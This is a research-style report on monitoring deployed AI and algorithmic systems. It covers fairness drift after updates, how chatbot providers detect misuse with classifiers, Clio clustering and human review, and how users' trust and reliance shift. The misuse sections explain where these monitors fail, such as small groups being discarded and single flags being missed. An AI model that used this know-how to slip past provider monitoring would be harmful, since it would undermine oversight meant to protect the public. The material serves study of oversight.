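Comparing the gap before and after an update is unreliable because the population may have changed in the meantime. The VA study avoided this by running the old version alongside the new one. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, turn the same idea into a formula:

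D = average over all periods of ( |gap in updated model| − |gap in frozen model| )

Both versions score the same cases, and a negative D means updating reduced the disparity. Keeping the frozen version takes little extra work, since it only has to score cases that the agency checks anyway.

Using absolute values biases the estimate. Even if two groups have the same true rate, chance makes their measured rates differ a little, and the absolute value counts every such difference as a positive gap. Suppose the frozen model flags 50 percent of each group, while the updated model flags 50 percent of one and 55 percent of the other, so the update has added 5 points of disparity. With 2,000 cases from the first group and 500 from the second in each period, chance inflates the frozen model's gap by about 2 points and the updated model's by almost nothing. The measured increase will therefore average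 only about 3 points. Averaging the results from ten such periods reduces the noise but doesn't remove this bias.

Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits in which the true change was known. With one common way of calculating a 95 percent confidence interval, 78 audits were correct and 3 were wrong. With another, applied to the same data, 376 were correct and 43 were wrong, including 13 that falsely reported a reduction in disparity. Most audits were inconclusive under either method. An agency that switches methods to get more definite answers may therefore also get more false reassurance. Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's own rate next to the gap, because a gap can also shrink when the better-off group's rate gets worse.

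### Correcting the gap directly

Unlike the VA updates, ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source package Fairlearn, is designed to improve fairness. It gives each group its own cut-offs so that the model makes positive predictions at similar rates for all groups. It works on a finished model's outputs, so the model doesn't need retraining. Narla tested it in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school admissions, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, education and a benchmark collection. The table counts the 21 combinations of model and dataset by the size of the gap in positive prediction rates before the correction.

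| Gap before correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The correction is probably more reliable for large gaps than its success rate of 9 out of 14 suggests. Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. The fifth disappeared when the tool chose its cut-offs using records the model had not been trained on.

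The evidence that corrections harm nearly fair models is weaker. All four combinations come from two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was only from 0.018 to 0.019. The largest increase, from 0.009 to 0.031, came from comparing types of business applying for farm loans, not groups of people. The eight evaluations also use data from only seven independent sources, because two use the same law school data.

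One of the successes is more worrying than the failures. A consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but only by raising the predicted default rate in every income quarter from under 4 percent to about 40 percent, when 20 percent of borrowers actually defaulted. Narla notes that the tool also changed what the cut-offs were optimized for, which may explain part of the rise. Still, a benefits agency could likewise reach parity by investigating ten times as many people, and this would look like a success on a dashboard that showed only the ratio.

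### Live systems outside medicine

Property tax offers unusually good data on a live system because sale prices continually show what homes are worth. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, uses a model to value homes. It reassesses each part of the county every three years, and the values mostly stay fixed in between. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) compared these values with sale prices to see whether the county taxed cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their value.

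Liu measures inequality in property assessments as a slope, where zero means equal treatment and a negative number means that cheaper homes are overvalued relative to expensive ones. In 2020 Chicago's slope was −0.43, so a home that sold for 2.7 times as much as another had an assessment-to-price ratio about 35 percent lower. Some of this gap is a statistical artefact, since a home that happens to sell for less than it is worth will look overvalued even if its assessment was right.

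The county introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. The model removed about half of the inequality in Chicago, a change worth roughly $660 a year to the owner of a $200,000 home relative to the owner of a $543,000 one. It made little difference in the north, where the old valuations were much more accurate. It had no detectable effect in the south, although that area had been as unequal as Chicago in 2017.

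Liu attributes most of the difference in the south to the housing market. From 2017 to 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Cheap homes gained value while their assessments stayed the same, so the overvaluation shrank, and the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county had reassessed anything. Then, in 2023, price growth in the cheapest neighbourhoods dropped from 19 percent a year to 4 percent. The new model had been trained on data from the boom, and it set values too high where prices had been rising fastest.

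Auditors would have praised the model if they had examined only Chicago in 2021, and called it useless if they had examined only the south in 2023. The Chicago estimate is uncertain because there are only three regions to compare and the county changed its data and procedures along with the model. The drift in the south is easier to establish because it happened while the assessments were frozen. Liu proposes starting an audit when prices in different parts of the market diverge, but has not tested whether this works better than a fixed schedule. The benefits agency could similarly start an audit when the mix of applications changes, as happened with the resettlement programme.

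A shrinking gap can also mislead. At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, staff use a commercial platform to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, but the overall rate also fell, from about 18 percent to 9. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have shrunk to about 3.3 points without any change in women's chances relative to men's. The lower overall rate could therefore account for more than half of the narrowing, and the rest can't be explained from the data.

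For jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted 7.4 percent of women and 9.5 percent of men. The totals didn't show this difference, since women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired. For the lowest-paid jobs, there was no significant difference between women and men. About a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. Comparing shortlisting rates can't reveal the exclusion of people missing from the data.

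The closest real counterpart to the invented benefits tool is a model that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to flag possible fraud in requests for benefit advances. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged each group with how often staff then confirmed fraud. In the year to March 2025, the model was more likely to flag people who were not UK nationals, but those flags were no more likely to be correct. For some age groups, flags were more frequent and less often correct. The model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. DWP kept it running and decided to retrain it.

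The published analyses don't show whether the model is becoming fairer. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the 2025 analysis, age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could measure, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. IMA (2026), from a UK watchdog for citizens' rights, reports that the department gave assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. There could still be a disparity by nationality, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. The VA models similarly drifted by race without using race as an input.

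Unlike many organizations, DWP sends staff a random control group of requests along with the flagged ones and doesn't tell them which are which. If that group is large enough, the department could use it to estimate how often the model wrongly flags legitimate claimants of each age or nationality.

### What to monitor by group

A model's overall results can get worse simply because it is being used on a different group of people. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a live suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In its first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. That number jumped in February 2021 and averaged 136 from then on, after the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group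 of patients. Among the original kind of patient, it was 22.

An overall figure can also improve while a minority group does worse, as would happen after the pooled recalibration of the benefits tool. The agency should therefore keep tracking the false-positive rate by group, as its harm register requires. It should also track the share of ineligible applications the tool misses and the calibration of its scores, since a change in either can explain a change in the false-positive rate. It should record how many people in each group apply and how many the tool flags, to see whether a group has stopped applying or a correction has achieved parity by flagging everyone. It should track missing group labels too, since too many could make it impossible to compare groups. The alarm limit should vary with group size because, as Ferrara points out, a fixed limit misses real disparities in large groups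 and raises false alarms in small ones.

Updates need a separate check before release. The agency can run the old and new versions on the same recent cases and compare each group's rates as well as the gap between groups. If the new version is better overall but wrongly flags more eligible people in group B, the owner of that row in the harm register should decide whether to release it, and the team that built it should have to offer an alternative.

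## Observing misuse in live AI services

Misuse is harder to measure than a fairness gap because it is rare, the people responsible have reasons to hide it, and developers seldom predict it, as the comparison with incident records showed. A quarterly check on a random sample can reveal a fairness gap, since every applicant belongs to some group and is either eligible or not, but companies that run large chatbots have had to develop other methods to find misuse. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), publish some of what they find.

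### From a flag to an investigation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence and other harm on ChatGPT. Automated systems first scan what users write and do. Some are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless". Others use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a deeper investigation or can be dismissed. OpenAI uses people for this review because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. For example, a historian might ask how a bombing was planned.

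Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Hash matching, which detects known images, produced 84 percent of them, and a classifier for uncatalogued images produced 13 percent. The difference may be because known images circulate more or because new ones are harder to detect.

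Providers also look for patterns across an account. OpenAI points out that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation or several conversations. Counting flags per account also reduces false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. A person with 20 harmless conversations has an 18 percent chance of at least one flag, but only a 0.1 percent chance of three or more. An account with five abusive conversations will almost certainly get at least three. This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but a crime novelist might trigger them every day. Counting also misses a person who makes only one dangerous request, so providers still need to review serious single flags.

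According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads on misuse come from partner organizations and public sources as well as the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers. It sometimes shares the findings with governments or other companies.

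### Grouping conversations with Clio

A classifier mostly finds the kinds of misuse it was built to find. To look for others, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced a system that groups large numbers of Claude conversations by content, so that analysts can study patterns without reading the conversations themselves. Similar methods already existed for general text. Clio applied the idea to conversations with an AI assistant and added several layers of privacy protection:

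1. A model summarizes each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings, the lists of numbers that Farsight also uses, and puts similar ones in the same group.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details.
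5. Another check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse and sort, for instance by how often Claude refused.

Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. This kind of coordination is not visible in any single conversation. Clio can also show where the classifiers keep flagging groups of plainly harmless conversations or fail to flag harmful ones.

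In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The test used tidy data with known topics, so it doesn't measure what share of real misuse Clio finds.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so price is hardly an obstacle, but a sample that size may be too small to reveal rare misuse. Suppose 10 million conversations include 1,000 abusive ones, all of the same kind. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could be extracted from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size, and at that setting Clio would discard the ten. A run on all 10 million would cost about $4,900 and could keep the abusive conversations. The published results also leave out business customers and software that calls Claude directly,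 so they describe only part of the service.

### Why most flags are wrong

Now apply the classifier from the earlier example to all 10 million conversations. It catches 950 of the 1,000 abusive ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,000, which is 99,990. The share of flags that are right is

950 / (950 + 99,990) = 0.94 percent

Harmless conversations outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to one, so if a classifier has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, more than 99 in 100 of its flags are wrong. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless conversations.

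A second stage of review helps a great deal. Suppose a slower model rereads each flagged conversation in full, keeping 90 percent of the true cases and 5 percent of the false alarms. Staff then review the remaining conversations, keeping 95 percent of the true cases and 2 percent of the false alarms.

| After this stage | Abusive conversations still flagged | Harmless conversations still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
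|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Second model | 855 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| Staff review | 812 | about 100 | 89% |

At five minutes per conversation, staff need about 490 hours with the second model and 8,400 without it. However, the whole process misses 188 abusive conversations, while the first classifier alone would miss 50.

The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. If a tenth of the first model's false alarms always trigger the second as well, about 14,500 harmless conversations reach the staff, and only 5.6 percent of the flags they read are correct. A second model that reads more context is therefore more useful than one that repeats the first test. Staff also run out of time in practice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing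 messages it had to review.

A provider's response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. After the first stage, the provider might decline a request or ask a question, since a mistake does the user little harm. Banning everyone flagged at that stage would shut out tens of thousands of innocent people. Even a mild response can cause trouble if users don't know about it, because they can't object. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

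### When to call the police

Finding misuse may not prevent harm if the provider's threshold for acting on it is too high. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for possible violence, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. About eight months later, Canadian police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

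OpenAI explained that the messages had shown no "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. The suspect had also opened a second account after the ban. Within a week of the first reports, OpenAI said it had since changed its policy and the new one would have led to a referral, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). OpenAI's April statement allows for referral even when a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

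A lower threshold for police referrals will catch more real threats, but it will also send more officers to the homes of people who were venting or writing fiction. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge that trade-off. The company made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report would be most useful if it included the number of cases staff considered for referral and what police found when they followed up.

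### Three recent disclosures

The best-documented cases are influence campaigns, in which people hide who they are to sway public opinion. Both companies use the Breakout Scale to rate how far a campaign spread. The scale runs from Category 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category 6.

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns. The Russian one mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, which described a supposed research institute whose local employees apparently didn't know that Russians controlled it. The operators also made fakes, including an audio clip released during protests in Bolivia in May, in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government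 denied this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*.

The operators also claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A member of the European Parliament then responded to a Polish article about it. OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5, its highest rating so far. However, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

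The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though a follower count doesn't show how many people read an article. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and a separate effort to post comments Category 2.

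OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns and shared information with the authorities, but it could not remove what the operators had already published. The earliest Iranian article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, took down its author pages, but posts on Daily Kos, a US site, were still up when NPR published its story.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the articles, but not the articles themselves. Most posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels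 generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI banned the accounts and rated the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations. In the largest by output, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Few real people seem to have responded, and Anthropic rated the operation Category 2. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category 4 because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Anthropic found that operation through a tip from outside researchers, and most of the others through its own detection and investigations. It banned the accounts, used what it learned to build new detectors, and shared technical details with other companies.

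The number of AI-written articles would be a poor measure of harm. The French agency produced about 90 times as many as the Iranian campaign but had less reach, according to the providers' ratings, because the Iranian campaign used outlets that already had readers.

### How far to trust the reports

All of these ratings come from the companies that banned the accounts. They have good evidence about what happened on their own services but much weaker evidence about what happened next. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe an operation once it goes live, so it relies on public reporting and data from other companies. In October 2024 OpenAI rated one campaign Category 3, largely because the campaign seemed to have partnerships with British websites. To its credit, OpenAI (2025) later reported that outside researchers, including a French government agency, had found these partnerships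 were probably fictional.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, and that it publishes them partly so other developers can recognize similar patterns. Published cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens and of how somebody caught it, but not of how common it is. A company also has little reason to publish a case it handled badly.

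Total bans avoid this selection but are hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million its January edition gives for the previous six months. The total includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, so it isn't a count of harmful acts. It isn't a count of people either, since one operator in Bangladesh used 29 accounts. The increase could come from more users, better detection or stricter enforcement as easily as from more misuse.

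The appeals are a little more informative. Anthropic received 398,000 and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6 percent of those appealed. It made about 42,000 mistakes if all the unappealed bans were correct, and about 1.2 million if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The actual number is probably in between, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow this range by having staff recheck a random sample of bans.

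These figures don't include misuse that nobody detects, and random checks are a poor way to find anything so rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were abusive, staff would read thousands of innocent people's conversations for each case they found. It takes less work to plant invented abusive conversations and count how many the system catches, as the benefits agency does with planted flags, though this covers only the kinds of misuse that testers can think of.

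Comparing two sources of leads can give a rough estimate of how many misuse campaigns there are. Suppose a provider detects 200 campaigns and outside researchers find 50, including 20 that the provider also detected. The provider has then detected 40 percent of the campaigns the researchers found. If it detects the same share of all campaigns, there are about 500. The true number is higher if both sources tend to find the same conspicuous campaigns. Providers could publish this overlap without revealing how their detectors work.

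A single provider also sees only part of what a person does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that this activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. OpenAI responds in the August report that even a minor use of ChatGPT can expose a much larger operation. That is a fair point, but it applies only to people who use ChatGPT. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computer. The developer doesn't receive those conversations, so it can't scan them for misuse or ban anyone, and detection falls to the sites where the results appear, the victims and the police. A fall in misuse on monitored services could therefore mean only that the misuse has moved elsewhere.

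### Privacy and detail in monitoring logs

Keeping more records of conversations helps a provider investigate misuse, but it also reveals more about the great majority of users, who have done nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and business plans.

| What the log contains | What it helps to find | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Account, time and number of requests | Automated or coordinated use | When and how often someone uses the service |
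| Classifier flags | Repeated misuse by one account | Suspicion based on a mistake |
| Summaries of large groups | New kinds of misuse involving many accounts | Little, if the private details really are gone |
| Full conversations | Intent and context | Anything the user wrote |

Providers reply that they limit who sees the most sensitive material. OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems with limited access and must keep what they see confidential. Clio keeps analysts from seeing full conversations, and an Anthropic audit covering 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's free-text summaries make formal privacy guarantees difficult, so they rely on tests like this one. If the groups averaged 50 conversations, the audit covered about 100 groups, and a clean result would still be consistent with private details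 in up to 3 percent of Clio's groups overall.

The protections also limit what Clio can find. It discards small groups to protect people with unusual problems, but this also hides people planning unusual kinds of misuse. A provider therefore needs a way to read full conversations, but it can require a specific reason each time, record who opened what, and delete conversations that reviewers have cleared. Deciding how long to keep the rest is harder. If a provider deleted everything after 30 days, investigators who discovered a campaign in its fifteenth month could read only the last 30 days of it.

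The benefits agency has an easier task because its rule on lookups is precise, and the access log in its harm register requires no data from the applications. The agency could still get many false alarms. If staff open files 500,000 times a year and in 1 percent of cases look outside their own caseload for a good reason but forget to record it, internal audit gets 5,000 alerts, or about 20 every working day. Requiring staff to enter a reason would prevent most of these alerts without collecting more data about applicants. Audit staff could then compare a sample of the stated reasons with the rota, because a caseworker looking up a neighbour could falsely enter "covering for a colleague".

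## Experiments and surveys on how users' trust changes

Users can cause harm without deliberately misusing a system, by accepting its mistakes or ignoring it when it is right. Trust drift, a change over time in how much people rely on a system, can lead to either problem. Some users stop using a useful system after seeing it make a mistake, while others stop checking a system because it is usually right.

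### Stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is how much users say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale, while reliance is how much they act on its output, such as how often they accept its recommendations. Neither shows whether users rely on the system appropriately, because that also depends on which recommendations were right.

People can distrust advice and still follow it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 fictional patients. An AI recommendation accompanied each case and was right for 10 patients and deliberately wrong for 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been right. They rated the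 wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also failed to accept about one in six of the right ones.

A hospital that looked only at the ratings would conclude that its staff could tell good advice from bad. The 50 percent figure probably doesn't apply to real clinics, because few hospitals would use a tool that was wrong more than half the time, and most participants were nurses judging diagnoses.

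### How a steady acceptance rate can hide a decline

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations a month, and 900 of them are right.

| | Month one | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 855 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 70 | 25 |
| Correct final decisions | 925 | 835 |

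In month one, users and the tool together make 925 correct decisions, 25 more than the tool would alone. By month six they make 835, so the organization would do better if users accepted every recommendation. Users have come to trust correct recommendations less and wrong ones more, which leaves the acceptance rate unchanged.

### Abandoning a useful system

The classic evidence that people give up on useful systems predates chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. Participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly chose whether participants first saw how practice forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither compared with the true answers. Participants then decided whether the model's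 forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus.

People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and almost twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers. Even so, in all four experiments, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even for those who had watched it beat the human forecaster, though in one experiment that result could be due to chance. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had watched the model. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

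Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the model's student forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average, but participants were wrong to switch to something worse. They made a single all-or-nothing choice, so the results apply more to first impressions than to months of use. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. The benefits agency could let caseworkers adjust scores a little, but it would have to check whether the adjustments made the scores better or worse.

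### Trusting a system that is wrong

Dietvorst and his co-authors showed people the true answer after every practice forecast, but many AI users never get such feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability. About half then discussed five of the questions with a language model, and the rest received one-line hints. In the first four conversations, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly with great confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer.

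The table shows how many of the students who talked to the model gave up their correct answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, students followed a model that had always been wrong about as readily as one that had always been right. Across the experiments, trust started high and fell only when people had evidence of errors. This may help explain why trust can drift in either direction, since people tend to lose trust over mistakes they can see but miss the others.

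The 67 percent figure shows that even justified trust carries a risk. Those students had good reason to rely on the model, and most of them then gave up an answer they had been almost sure of because the model disagreed. A good track record is little help in judging whether the next recommendation is right, so users still need a way to check individual cases.

These were short conversations in a single session, and the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment closer to professional use, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was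 wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so even they could not be relied on to catch wrong suggestions.

The benefits agency can easily provide some of the missing feedback. When an investigation clears an applicant, the agency should tell the caseworker who accepted the flag, who may otherwise never find out.

### Reliance in everyday work

Over months of real work, it is hard to tell whether users have become careless or the system has improved. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Reviewers also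 wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for the rise in approval rates, partly because the reviewers whose rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer problems have less to comment on. The AI agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. A project could learn more by counting how many approved changes later needed repair.

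Planted errors, like the wrong flags in the benefits agency's queue, avoid this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. It also reports that only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command, and that the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The company was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake.

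Users who approve fewer steps may also be supervising differently. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarizes an Anthropic study in which new users let the coding agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that people may be setting more ambitious tasks as the product improves. These figures don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

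Faster decisions are an equally ambiguous sign of trust. In the *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, the share of doctors who reached a decision within 30 minutes rose from 40 percent after three months with an AI tool to 68 percent after six months. The doctors may have become more skilled with the tool or checked it less. Learning about a system's flaws doesn't always lower trust. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI system over time although they recognized its imperfections.

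### Restoring trust after an error

Much of the experimental work on repairing trust involves robots. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective responses to a failure, and specific explanations work better than generic ones. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results from apologies, denials, promises and explanations, including an experiment in which none of them brought trust back to its earlier level. The robot in that experiment kept making mistakes, however, so trust may have had too little time to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that these responses lose their effect as errors accumulate, and that a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than simpler responses do. A provider should therefore avoid promising that an error will not happen again until it has fixed the cause. An apology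 that restores trust in a system that is still broken makes over-reliance worse.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a language-model tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks clinicians' notes and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge the alert but can ignore its advice. Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians, chosen at random. For the others, it ran silently in the background for comparison.

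At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same share as those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda did not begin by urging everyone to trust the tool:

1. Managers reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound.
2. Staff watched clinicians at work and discovered that many alerts arrived too late to be useful.
3. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.
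4. Respected colleagues explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached people individually.
5. Managers showed each clinician how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'.

The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40 percent among those without it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the next seven weeks, they made 13 percent fewer. Independent physicians judged the errors without knowing who had used the tool.

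The study can't separate the effect of faster alerts from that of coaching. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the work and took part in the analysis. The physicians also judged written records, which clinicians can improve without changing how they treat patients. Still, these results are stronger evidence than a rise in trust ratings would be, because they link a change in reliance to fewer recorded errors.

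Aiming for zero unresolved alerts would be a mistake. When clinicians left a treatment alert red, physicians found a serious treatment error in 68 percent of cases, so in roughly a third the clinician may have been right to ignore it. Low use can also have causes other than distrust. A separate study at Penda, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians used the tool in 47 percent of visits eight months after its introduction, and that some skipped it because they felt confident about the case.

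### What surveys can show

Surveys can identify problems that many workplaces share. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 percent of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from AI agents, and about half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Organizations that rely on such review therefore have reason to test it. But the survey covers many tools and projects, so it can't show whether reviewers on any one team are missing errors.

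Repeating a survey can reveal a trend without explaining it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants three times and found that confidence in AI-assisted answers to one complex problem rose from 63.6 to 93.8 percent. Participants' ability to solve such problems alone did not improve as much. Higher confidence may be justified if the AI has improved, but people who can't solve the problem themselves are poorly placed to judge.

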